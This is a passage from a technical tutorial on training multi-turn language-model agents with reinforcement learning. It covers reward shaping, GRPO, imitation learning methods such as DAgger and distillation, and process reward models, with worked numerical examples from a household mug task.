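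The ideal $\Phi$ is the optimal value function, as Klassen (2016) explains in lecture slides on the 1999 theorem. Values are useful because, if $\Phi$ is the chance of success under the current policy, each turn earns its true advantage. With the chances invented earlier for the mug task, heating the mug earns $0.85 - 0.60 = 0.25$.

If $\Phi$ were instead high at the sink, the agent would keep going there until enough outcome rewards had corrected it. In practice, developers stop training after a limited number of updates, so a bad potential can still leave them with a worse agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists convergence "5–50× faster" among the theoretical guarantees of potential-based shaping, but the theorem does not support any such figure.

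### Why GRPO cancels the potential

All rollouts in a GRPO group begin in the same state (*JKO-GRPO*, 2026), so adding potential-based rewards to each rollout's total changes every total by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. With $\Phi(s_0) = 0.25$, the rewards of the four mug rollouts change from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The deviations from the group mean are unchanged and the standard deviation is still 0.5, so the advantages remain 1.5 for the successful rollout and −0.5 for the others. The potential has no effect on training, however carefully it is designed, and a group in which every rollout fails still produces only zero advantages.

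The potential does have an effect if the developer doesn't set it to zero in the final state. *PhysEDA* (2026), on automated chip design, gives an example. Every attempt starts from an empty layout, so the starting potential is constant and the added reward depends only on the final layout. For an agent, this amounts to partial credit for the state in which the attempt ended, much like the milestone fraction that Zheng and colleagues give to failed rollouts. Partial credit helps when every rollout in a group fails, but it can change which policy is best because it breaks the condition on final states.

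Potentials become useful when the method computes credit turn by turn. If each turn receives only the rewards from that turn onward, the sum runs from $s_t$ to the end and, without discounting, comes to

$$R(\tau) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The potential now acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to show whether the result was better or worse than expected. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies the lack of such a baseline as GRPO's main limitation over several turns. The group mean estimates the value of the starting state, but the advantage at a later turn depends on the value of the state the agent has reached.

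At the microwave, for example, the agent's chance of success is 0.60, and heating the mug raises it to 0.85. With the starting value of 0.25 as the baseline, heating receives a credit of 0.75 in successful rollouts and −0.25 in failed ones, which averages 0.60. With $\Phi = 0.60$ as the baseline, the credit is 0.40 or −0.60, which averages 0.25, the true advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes the gap as a growing bias. However, this bias is in the estimated advantage and is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels out of the average update, leaving aside GRPO's normalization and clipping. The better baseline does reduce noise, lowering the average squared credit for heating from about 0.49 to 0.19.

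A baseline can't correct the credit in a single unlucky rollout. In rollout B, where the agent heats the mug and then leaves it on the countertop, heating earns −0.60. Crediting each turn only with its own change in potential would give heating 0.25 in both rollouts. This is much more informative if the potential is close to the true value, but it drops the rest of the sum and so loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If the potential is bad, the agent would learn to raise it whether or not that helps with the task.

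Normalizing step rewards can also break the cancellation. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that divides the rewards at each turn by their standard deviation within the group before adding them up. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 on the turn when the agent picks up the mug and 0.10 on the turn when it puts the mug down. Ignoring the means, which are the same for every rollout, the pick-up reward of 0.1 becomes 2 and the put-down reward of −0.1 becomes −1, so the agent again gains reward by going through the loop.

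### Potentials from language models

Writing a potential by hand takes the same knowledge of the task as writing a rule, so several groups obtained potentials from models in 2026. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn of a search agent by how much it raises the log-likelihood that a teacher model assigns to the correct answer. The teacher is a copy of the agent, either frozen or refreshed during training. If a search raises the probability of the answer from 0.05 to 0.40, the reward is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, before any scaling. If a later, distracting search lowers the probability to 0.05 again, the agent loses the same amount, so it can't gain by finding and losing the same evidence. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, *TIPS* improved average exact match by 11.8% and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, by 13.6% relative to PPO. These gains are evidence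 that the extra signal helps, but they don't show how much the potential form contributed.

This potential requires the correct answer during training. *Self-induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and Han, 2026) proposes a potential for tasks that have neither a reference answer nor a reliable program to check results.

Müller and Kudenko, working with simulated robots, show a vision-language model pairs of images, ask which is closer to the goal, and train a potential on its answers. Because errors in the potential don't change the best policy, they can use a small model that costs less to run but makes more mistakes. Their agents still learned faster with the potential than without it, and the speedup depended on how accurate the model's answers were.

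Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model divide a task into subgoals and rate progress on the current subgoal from 0 to 1. They argue that the ratings do not change which policies are optimal, however wrong the ratings are, but they do not claim that the method speeds up learning. In a test on a three-state problem, the best policy stayed the same even with potentials up to 20 times as large as the reward.

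Their formula, however, uses the old subgoal in both terms:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g).$$

Suppose the agent completes a subgoal, which raises its rating to 1, and the next subgoal starts with a rating of 0. The following turn then subtracts 0 instead of 1, so the agent keeps a permanent bonus for each completed subgoal. In Hounwanou and colleagues' test of the planner, plans had eight subgoals on average, so the bonuses could total about 8 points if a full rating counts as one point. Their agent also receives a new plan when it gets stuck, possibly with more subgoals to complete. The three-state check could not detect the problem because it assigns potentials to states alone. Using the new subgoal $g'$ in the first term, $\gamma\,\Phi(s', g') - \Phi(s, g)$, would restore the cancellation.

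### Step rewards without the guarantee

Most step rewards in use are ordinary bonuses. Yi and Song train a controller that decides whether an agent should next retrieve information, check its work, revise it or submit. They prove that a bonus for actions such as checking can change the best policy. For instance, if an unnecessary check uses up a turn and lowers the chance of success by 0.02, a bonus of 0.05 makes the check worthwhile. They give their controller no such bonus.

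The possible damage depends on whether the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly. If the agent can earn at most 0.1 in bonus per attempt, the policy that is best with the bonus can fall short of the true best policy by at most 0.1 in expected outcome reward, or 10 percentage points of success. In the pick-up loop, only the number of turns limits the total bonus.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested step rewards that the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote as program code, without requiring them to take the potential form. Small agents trained on these rewards in MiniGrid, a collection of grid puzzles. One common failure was "reward flooding", in which agents collect so many bonuses that the reward for finishing hardly matters. In a puzzle with lava to avoid, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without step rewards and 38.2% with the model's first attempt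 at a reward, averaged over ten runs that varied widely.

In a harder puzzle, where the agent has to find a key and open a door before it can reach the goal, success was 2.3% without step rewards. It rose to 97.6% after the model revised its code in response to short test runs. A reward without any guarantee can thus help an agent learn a task it would otherwise almost always fail. It is less clear that the revisions themselves caused the improvement. Giving the model a fixed list of common failures provided much of the same benefit. When Wang, Tang and colleagues gave the first attempt and the revisions the same guidance, none of six comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests.

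Their warning sign for flooding, an average total reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%, is simple to reuse. An agent stuck in the pick-up loop, with a reward of 1.5 and no successes, would trigger it.

### When the outcome alone is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether step rewards provide information that outcomes lack. They compare two versions of a dataset of recorded attempts. One version lists the true reward of each step, and the other only the total for each attempt. Their method for the second version fits a step-reward function whose sums match the recorded totals, uses it to fill in the missing values, and then runs any algorithm designed for step rewards. For a policy $\pi$, the error from using the fitted rewards $\hat r$ is at most, up to a constant,

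$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $H$ is the number of turns, $n$ the number of attempts and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions. The true reward function has to be among the candidates, and totals have to lie between 0 and 1. A fixed policy has to have collected the attempts in advance.

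The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the policy that collected the data did. Suppose that policy chose between two actions at random on each of 20 turns, and that the state records only the turn number. A new policy that always chooses the first action takes it twice as often as the data-collecting policy did, so $C = 2$. But its full sequence of actions appears, on average, in only one of every $2^{20}$ attempts in the data, or about one in a million. A simpler analysis that compares whole attempts would therefore put about a million in the bound instead of 2. Jia and colleagues conclude from this improvement that outcome feedback is statistically no harder to learn from than step feedback, "up to polynomial factors in horizon".

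Those factors can be large. The $H^{3/2}$ in the error becomes $H^3$ in the number of attempts needed, a factor of 8,000 for 20 turns, though this is a worst-case bound and not a measurement. The bigger difficulty for language-model agents is that their state includes everything they have read and written, so only one history leads to each state. The ratio for states and actions is then essentially the ratio for whole attempts, and $C$ in the example returns to about a million. Jia and colleagues note this for language models that treat each token as an action. They also leave open whether their method extends to online training, in which the agent keeps producing new attempts, as in GRPO.

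In the mug task, the true reward is zero at every step but the last, so both versions of the dataset contain the same information. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a scorer that estimates progress would help.

### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Jia and colleagues' other main result applies directly to such scorers. Take any fixed policy $\mu$, good or bad, and reward the agent at each turn with $\mu$'s advantage for the action it chose. The expected total for a policy $\pi$ is then

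$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

The best policy stays the same because $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. The advantage is, on average, the original reward plus the change in $\mu$'s value, so this is potential-based shaping with $\Phi = V^\mu$.

Q-values don't have this property. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the agent chooses between two rooms and then takes an action there. The better action gives a reward of 1 in room b and 2/3 in room c, while the worse action gives 0 in room b and 1/2 in room c. The policy $\mu$ goes to room b but always takes the worse action.

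| Route, with the better action at the end | True reward | Sum of $\mu$'s Q-values | Sum of $\mu$'s advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent rewarded with Q-values goes to room c and loses 1/3. The Q-value of choosing room c already includes the reward $\mu$ would earn there, and the agent is then rewarded again for its action in the room. In the mug task, an agent rewarded with Q-values could stand in front of the cabinet with the hot mug and collect about 0.95 for every turn it waits, as long as it kept enough turns to finish. An agent rewarded with advantages would earn nothing by waiting there.

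The guarantee for advantages weakens when a model has to estimate them. The possible loss grows with the number of turns and with the estimation error. The estimates also have to be accurate in every state that any policy could reach, including states the current agent never visits.

Q-values are still safe for choosing among candidate actions in a single state. An action's Q-value and its advantage differ by $V^\mu(s)$, which is the same for every candidate, so both rank the candidates identically. Q-values cause a problem only when a training method sums them over several turns.

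## Imitating an expert and learning rewards from demonstrations

With demonstrations, the developer doesn't have to describe progress in a rule or a potential function. The expert can be a person, a scripted program or a stronger language model. Each expert action shows what to do in one state, so it can serve as a step signal even if nobody can explain why the action was right.

### Copying the expert's actions

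Behaviour cloning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, trains the agent to reproduce the expert's text. For a dataset $D^*$ of states $s$ and expert actions $a^*$, each made up of tokens $a^*_1, a^*_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb E_{(s,a^*)\sim D^*}\Big[\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(a^*_j \mid s, a^*_{<j})\Big].$$

The imitation loss for a single action is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gives the whole action. If the expert heats the mug and the agent gives that command a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and it falls to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

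Behavior cloning needs no reward and no attempts by the agent. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) write cloning and reinforcement learning as one formula. Cloning is the case where all states and actions come from the expert and every action has a weight of 1 instead of the advantage used in reinforcement learning. Cloning therefore gives every expert action equal credit. If the expert washed a mug before heating it, the agent learns to wash mugs as firmly as it learns to heat them, even if the task didn't require washing.

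### How small mistakes add up

Demonstrations cover only the states the expert reached, but the agent's own actions can lead it to others. For example, after one mistake it may be holding a plate when every demonstration shows the expert holding a mug.

Suppose a cloned agent departs from the expert's choice 1% of the time in familiar states and gets every later turn wrong once it has departed. Over 30 turns, it has a 74% chance of never departing ($0.99^{30}$) and makes 4.2 mistakes on average. Over 60 turns, it averages 15.2 mistakes, 3.6 times as many. An agent that recovered immediately from each mistake would average 0.3 mistakes over 30 turns and 0.6 over 60, so doubling the task's length would only double its mistakes.

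Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Let $T$ be the number of turns, $\epsilon$ the agent's error rate in the expert's states, and $\pi^*$ the expert's policy. If each turn can cost at most 1, then

$$\text{cost}(\pi) \le \text{cost}(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

For the agent above, the bound allows 9 extra mistakes over 30 turns and 36 over 60, about twice the actual numbers. The bound is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems where the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$.

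The $T^2$ factor matters less when the agent's only reward is 1 for success. Each attempt can then lose at most 1, however many mistakes the agent makes, so its success rate is below the expert's by at most the probability that it ever departs from the expert's actions. That probability is at most $T\epsilon$, or 30 percentage points over 30 turns with $\epsilon = 0.01$. The actual gap depends on whether the agent can recover after departing.

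Language-model agents drift in this way. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran an expert and two agents trained to imitate its demonstrations 50 times each on ten software bugs. They converted the history at each turn into a vector and measured the distance between the agents' vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising.

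### Asking the expert about the agent's own states

The remedy from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary cloning and then repeats a loop:

1. The current agent attempts the tasks. In early rounds the expert may take over some of the turns.

2. The expert states what it would have done in each state visited.

3. These pairs join all the earlier data, and the agent trains on the whole set.

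The developer keeps whichever version does best on validation tasks. In the mug task, an agent that has picked up a plate now gets a label for that situation, such as "put the plate back."

Ross and colleagues show what this achieves. Let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate in the states the agent itself visits, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Then

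$$\text{cost}(\pi) \le \text{cost}(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

If the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of at most $u = 0.05$ in the chance of success, an agent with a 1% error rate over 30 turns loses at most 1.5 percentage points. In WebShop, clicking "Buy" on the wrong product can lose nearly the whole reward, so $u$ is close to 1 and the bound returns to about 30 points. DAgger teaches the agent to recover from mistakes, which doesn't help after a purchase that can't be undone.

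Labelling every state would take a person a very long time, so recent versions use a stronger model as the expert. In Lauffer and colleagues' simpler version, the agent starts each attempt and the expert takes over at a random turn, up to turn 30, with no hint that another model wrote the earlier part. In one attempt, the agent looked for a bug for 29 turns without finding it, and the expert then found it, fixed it and tested the fix. Because the expert finishes each attempt, the researchers can run the project's tests and discard failures. Ordinary DAgger doesn't allow this because it collects only a single expert action per state, not a complete attempt.

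They trained a 32-billion-parameter agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The agent solved 31.2% at the start. Training on another 3,000 full demonstrations raised this to 36.0%, while training instead on 961 demonstrations and 961 corrected attempts raised it to 39.0%. The 961 corrected attempts therefore helped more than about 2,000 more demonstrations did.

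Those results depend on training only on the expert's turns. When Lauffer and colleagues also included the agent's own turns, the success rate was 31.8%, although every attempt in the data had ended with working code. A test of the final code therefore doesn't show that the steps leading to it were worth copying. The researchers also had to remove successful attempts that contained long loops, such as 20 or more file-reading commands in a row, because leaving them in cut success to 36.4%.

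### Having the expert score every token

On-policy distillation also uses the agent's own attempts, but the expert supplies probabilities instead of actions. (Papers on this method call the expert the teacher and the agent the student.) Each token $a_j$ that the agent writes earns

$$\log \pi^*(a_j \mid s, a_{<j}) - \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s, a_{<j}).$$

If the agent gave a token a probability of 0.9 and the expert would have given it 0.5, the reward is −0.59. If the expert would have given it 0.001, the reward is −6.8. The average penalty over the agent's own tokens is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The method needs the expert's token probabilities, so the expert can't be a closed model that returns only text.

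Li, Qiang and colleagues compared cloning, distillation and DAgger on the 466 tasks of SWE-bench Verified that ran in their setup. All three methods used the same 30-billion-parameter expert. In their version of DAgger, either the agent or the expert is picked at random to act at each turn. The expert is picked less often as training goes on, but it labels every state, including those where the agent acts.

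| Training | 4-billion-parameter agent | 8-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger solved 17 or 18 more tasks than distillation at each agent size. The margin is modest, but the methods rank in the same order for both agents. Li, Qiang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the start of training, when a weak agent's attempts soon go wrong and the expert has to comment on failures. With about 3,000 training samples, DAgger solved 20 of 100 test tasks and distillation solved 13.

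In ALFWorld, distillation raised the agent's success rate far more than cloning did. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter expert that GRPO had trained to 85.7% success on the same kind of chores. A 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 7.9% to 32.1% with cloning and to 65.7% with distillation.

The same method can also fail almost completely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter agent with a general-purpose 30-billion-parameter expert, and its success rate in ALFWorld fell to 0.3%. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, got 23.6% with models of the same sizes from the same family, so the collapse probably depends on details of the training setup.

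Both groups ran into the same problem, though: the expert gives the agent's text lower and lower probability as the turns go by. Li, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent has led the expert into states that are unfamiliar to the expert too, where its judgement is less reliable. Low probability could also mean that the agent is making worse choices. If their explanation is right, asking the expert about the agent's own states solves the coverage problem only in states where the expert knows what to do.

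Their remedies limit how far the agent can stray early in training. In one of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' two variants, the agent is limited to one turn at first, and the limit rises by one every two training steps. This raised the 3-billion-parameter agent's score from 65.7% to 81.4%. Li, Zheng and colleagues let the expert play all the turns at first, then fewer, and none after 80% of training. Their 1.7-billion-parameter agent succeeded 19.9% of the time on average across ALFWorld, WebShop and a simulator of science experiments, compared with 16.1% for plain distillation.

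This works only if the expert is phased out. When Li, Zheng and colleagues kept the expert's share of turns fixed at a quarter, a half or three quarters, success fell from 16.1% to 15.6% to 14.8% as the share increased, while scores for partial progress rose. They attribute this to the agent learning to reproduce intermediate steps but getting too little practice at finishing without help.

### Rewards for matching the expert

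An expert's actions can also be used to compute rewards. The agent acts in a state from a demonstration, and a program scores how similar its action is to the expert's, as in Qian and colleagues' tool-call reward. According to *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), StepAgent (2024) derives its step rewards by imitating expert trajectories and reflecting on them. Supervised Reinforcement Learning (2025) has the model reason in its own words and then scores only the action. This is the main advantage over cloning, which trains the agent to copy the expert's reasoning word for word whenever the demonstrations include it.

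The main objection is that a valid action the expert didn't take counts as wrong. Suppose there are two mugs and a cup on the shelf, and the expert typed "take mug 1 from shelf 1". Taking mug 2 would be just as good, but taking the cup would be useless. A rule that requires an exact match gives both alternatives zero. A simple rule for partial credit divides twice the number of matching words by the total number of words in both commands. Each alternative shares five of its six words with the expert's command, so both score $10/12$, or 0.83, and the rule still doesn't separate the good action from the useless one.

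With GRPO, word similarity may not even make the penalties milder. If the agent makes four attempts at this step, two with mug 1 and two with mug 2, exact matching gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, while word similarity gives 1, 1, 0.83 and 0.83. GRPO's normalization removes the difference in scale, so both sets of rewards give advantages of 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. The agent therefore learns to avoid mug 2 equally strongly with either reward.

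How much harm this does depends on the task. Taking mug 2 adds to the error rate $\epsilon$ in DAgger's bound but doesn't worsen the result, because the expert could finish just as well from there. In a chore with one sensible next step, disagreeing with the expert is usually a mistake. But there are many good ways to phrase a search query, so a matching reward would mostly teach the agent the expert's wording.

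Distillation reduces the problem. An expert that would take either mug with equal probability penalizes neither choice much, whereas a single recorded action hides the expert's indifference. A more direct solution is to measure how much worse each action is, rather than which one the expert would choose. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that earlier interactive methods, including DAgger, don't use information about the cost of actions. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, does, so both actions have the same cost if the expert can finish equally well with either mug.

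### InversePRM, step by step

The methods so far compare single actions. Choudhury describes a way to learn a process reward model from demonstrations, called InversePRM, which also takes into account where an action leads. It needs no outcome reward. It belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour earns more than anyone else's. The search is a contest: a reward function tries to score the expert above the agent, the agent then trains to raise its own score, and the two alternate:

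$$\min_\pi \max_r \; \mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb E_{\pi}[r(s,a)].$$

Each round of InversePRM uses two sets of transitions, one from the expert and one from the agent. A transition consists of a state, the action taken and the next state. Expert transitions are labelled 1 and agent transitions 0. The current agent attempts tasks, and its transitions are added to those of all earlier versions of the agent, so that the reward function's training still covers old mistakes. For every transition in both sets, the current agent also proposes an action $a'$ in the next state $s'$.

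The next step links rewards to Q-values. A Q-value is the reward for the present action plus the discounted Q-value of what follows, so the present reward is the difference between the two:

$$r(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

In the mug task, with the success chances invented earlier and $\gamma = 1$, heating the mug has a Q-value of 0.85, and the next state also has a value of 0.85. The difference is 0, which is correct because the task gives no reward until the end. InversePRM applies the identity to a different reward, which is high for transitions typical of the expert, so its Q-values estimate how expert-like the rest of the attempt will be. The identity lets Choudhury train one model to learn these Q-values directly, instead of learning the reward first and then running a full round of training to obtain Q-values for it.

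Write $\Delta$ for the difference $Q_\phi(s,a) - \gamma\,Q_\phi(s',a')$, where $Q_\phi$ is the model in training. The sigmoid function $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ turns it into a probability that the transition came from the expert, and the loss is that of an ordinary classifier:

$$\mathcal L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big] - \mathbb E_{\text{agent}}\big[\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\big].$$

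(The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, which must be a slip, since minimizing it would train the model to classify the agent's transitions as the expert's.) Suppose the model gives an action a Q-value of 2.0 and the agent's next action 0.5. Then $\Delta$ is 1.5 and $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the transition came from the expert and 1.70 if it came from the agent. In the agent's case, training will lower the first Q-value or raise the second.

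In the last step, the agent trains to choose actions with high Q-values while a KL penalty keeps it close to its previous version:

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\phi(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}\big).$$

The agent drafts two responses in the same state, the model ranks them, and training favours the higher-ranked one. The method never adds up Q-values over several turns, so it avoids the problem that Jia and colleagues found with them.

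The classifier still gives a low score to a valid action if the expert rarely takes it. With equal amounts of expert and agent data, a perfect classifier would make $\Delta$ the logarithm of the ratio of a transition's frequency in the expert's data to its frequency in the agent's. If only the agent takes mug 2, that turn scores badly. But the turn's Q-value also includes the scores of later turns. Heating the mug and carrying it to the cabinet resemble the demonstrations whichever mug it is, so those turns can make up for much of the loss. An agent holding a plate likewise gains by putting it back if that returns the agent to states the expert visited. Rewards for matching the expert on single steps can't compensate for an unusual action in this way.

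Another risk is that the classifier learns to recognize the expert by a shortcut. The agent's actions include its written reasoning, so a characteristic phrase unrelated to the task could distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. Choudhury's results suggest that the classifier did not rely mainly on such shortcuts. With 10,000 demonstrations from an expert that succeeded 91.0% of the time in ALFWorld, two rounds of training raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 64.9% to 86.6%.

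### Shaping with a reference policy's advantage

Choudhury also studied a case that many developers face, where the only available expert is mediocre and new rollouts are scarce. The reference policy $\mu$ succeeded in 65% of ALFWorld tasks, and training for the process reward model was limited to 10,000 rollouts.

The usual approach is to clone the reference policy and then continue with reinforcement learning. The cloned agent started at 64%, fell to 32% during training on the process reward model's scores, and then recovered. The scores were noisy because there were so few rollouts, and the agent unlearned part of what it had copied. Choudhury points out that a better imitation method such as DAgger would not have prevented this, because the reference policy is not used once reinforcement learning begins.

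The alternative keeps the reference involved. The process reward model trains on a target $y$ that mixes the reference's advantage with the usual Q-value estimate:

$$y = \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Choudhury computes the advantage as the reward plus the discounted change in the reference's value from one state to the next. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original target, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is AggreVaTe.

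Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the noisy estimates of $Q^\pi$ are 0.55 for heating the mug and 0.60 for walking away. An agent that acts on these estimates walks away. If the reference's advantages are 0.2 for heating and −0.1 for walking away, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ the targets become 0.375 and 0.25, so heating, the right action, scores higher.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, training was much more stable and success rose steadily over 700 steps to 82%, well above both the reference and the cloned starting point. The comparison with the unshaped run isn't entirely fair, however, because Choudhury fitted the reference's values on 70,000 of its rollouts, so the shaped run used eight times as much experience. Part of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than the mixture. This hardly matters to a developer who already has many old rollouts, but one who would have to collect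 them needs to know whether 80,000 rollouts of the agent itself would have worked as well.

The reference's advantage is also biased against moves that only a more skilful agent could exploit, because it measures how good an action is if the reference takes over afterwards. Jia and colleagues' guarantee for advantages does not remove this bias. The guarantee applies to an agent that maximizes the sum of advantages over the whole attempt, while Choudhury's agent maximizes the mixed target one turn at a time. With $\alpha = 1$ and accurate advantages, Choudhury's agent performs at least as well as the reference but may not reach the best policy. The other part of the mixture, which comes from the outcomes of the agent's own rollouts, allows it to improve further.

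### The expert's ceiling

An agent that only imitates is unlikely to surpass its expert, which *ATOD* (2026) calls the "teacher-ceiling problem". In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the general-purpose 30-billion-parameter expert solved 39.6% of ALFWorld tasks, and the best 4-billion-parameter agent trained with it solved 39.4%. Their much smaller expert, trained on the task itself, solved 85.7% and produced far better agents. They conclude that an expert's skill at the task matters more than its size.

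Agents reported to outperform their experts may do so only on some measures or by a small margin. Li, Zheng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent had a higher average score than its expert (42.6 against 41.4), which includes partial credit, but a lower average success rate (25.4% against 27.7%). Wang, Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent beat its expert by 0.7 percentage points, or about one task, on each of the two usual ALFWorld test sets.

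Wang, Zhang and colleagues also built a set of 121 hard tasks, chosen because the expert had failed all ten of its attempts at them. The agent solved 20.7% of these tasks and the expert 6.6%. Any agent of similar ability but with different weaknesses would do better than the expert on such a set. The result therefore shows that the agent is not an exact copy of the expert. A higher success rate on tasks chosen without regard to either of them would be stronger evidence that the agent is better.

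The shaped agent is the clearest case of an agent outperforming its expert, scoring 82% against the expert's 65%, and half of its training target came from outcomes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' strong expert also learned from outcomes, through GRPO training on ALFWorld's success reward. Distillation then transferred most of that expert's skill to a smaller model, but it could not have created the skill.

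## Step scores trained on the agent's own rollouts

An agent can also learn step by step without an expert or hand-written rules, as long as a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. The agent tries the same task many times, and each action's score is how often the agent succeeds after taking it. Researchers then usually train a process reward model on these scores so that it can score situations that never came up in the rollouts.

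### From outcomes to step labels

The simplest label is the Monte Carlo estimate, the average final reward of the rollouts that reach state $s$ and take action $a$ there. If $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ are those rollouts,

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i).$$

Suppose the agent reaches the microwave with the mug in nine rollouts and tries three different actions from there.

| Action at the microwave | Final rewards | Estimated Q-value | Estimated advantage |
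|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the mug | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +0.31 |
| Go to the countertop | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| Go to the cabinet with the cold mug | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.44 |

The state's estimated value is 0.44, the average over all nine rollouts. In one rollout the agent heated the mug and still failed. GRPO would penalize heating in that rollout, while the Monte Carlo label for heating is 0.75 in all four rollouts where the agent heated the mug. The cabinet's label of zero is too low, since the agent could still turn back and heat the mug, but two rollouts are too few to show that.

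Small samples are a serious limitation. With 16 rollouts and an even chance of success, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 12.5 percentage points. If two actions' chances of success differ by 5 points, it takes about 800 rollouts of each for that difference to equal two standard errors. Researchers instead accept noisy labels and rely on the trained model to average over similar situations.

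The method comes from work on math problems. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cut written solutions off after each step, had a language model complete each one eight times, and checked the answers. A step's soft label is the share of completions that are correct, and its hard label is 1 if any completion is correct. The paper used hard labels for training because they fit standard language-model training without changes to the model. But a hard label discards most of the information about how often a step leads to a correct answer. With eight completions, a step with a 10% chance of success gets a 1 about 57% of the time, and a step with a 50% chance almost always does. In the mug task, washing the mug and heating it would both get a 1.

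Even so, PPO with step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 28.6% to 33.0%, while PPO with a model that scores only whole solutions raised it to 31.3%.

A model can resume a half-finished solution at any point because it is only text, but resuming a half-finished household chore requires putting the simulator back into the same state. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) did this for agents in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, exploring onwards from every step and averaging the rewards. With this method, an eight-turn attempt with 16 continuations after every turn but the last needs 112 extra rollouts.

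### Choudhury's AgentPRM

Choudhury's method, called AgentPRM, never resumes an attempt in the middle. It repeats four stages:

1. The current agent attempts each task several times from the start. Each round collects 10,000 rollouts.

2. A program files every rollout under each state and action it contains. Where several rollouts contain an identical pair, the program averages the discounted rewards that followed, and it rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1.

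3. The process reward model $Q_\phi$ trains to predict these targets.

4. The agent trains to choose actions with high scores, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the agent from the previous round.

At the end, the developer keeps whichever agent did best on validation tasks. The loss in the third stage is a soft cross-entropy, where "soft" means that the target can be a fraction:

$$\mathcal L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb E\Big[\hat Q \log Q_\phi(s,a) + (1-\hat Q)\log\big(1-Q_\phi(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

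The target for heating the mug is 0.75. The loss is 0.69 if the model predicts 0.5, 0.56 if it predicts 0.75 and 0.79 if it predicts 0.95. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so an overconfident prediction increases it.

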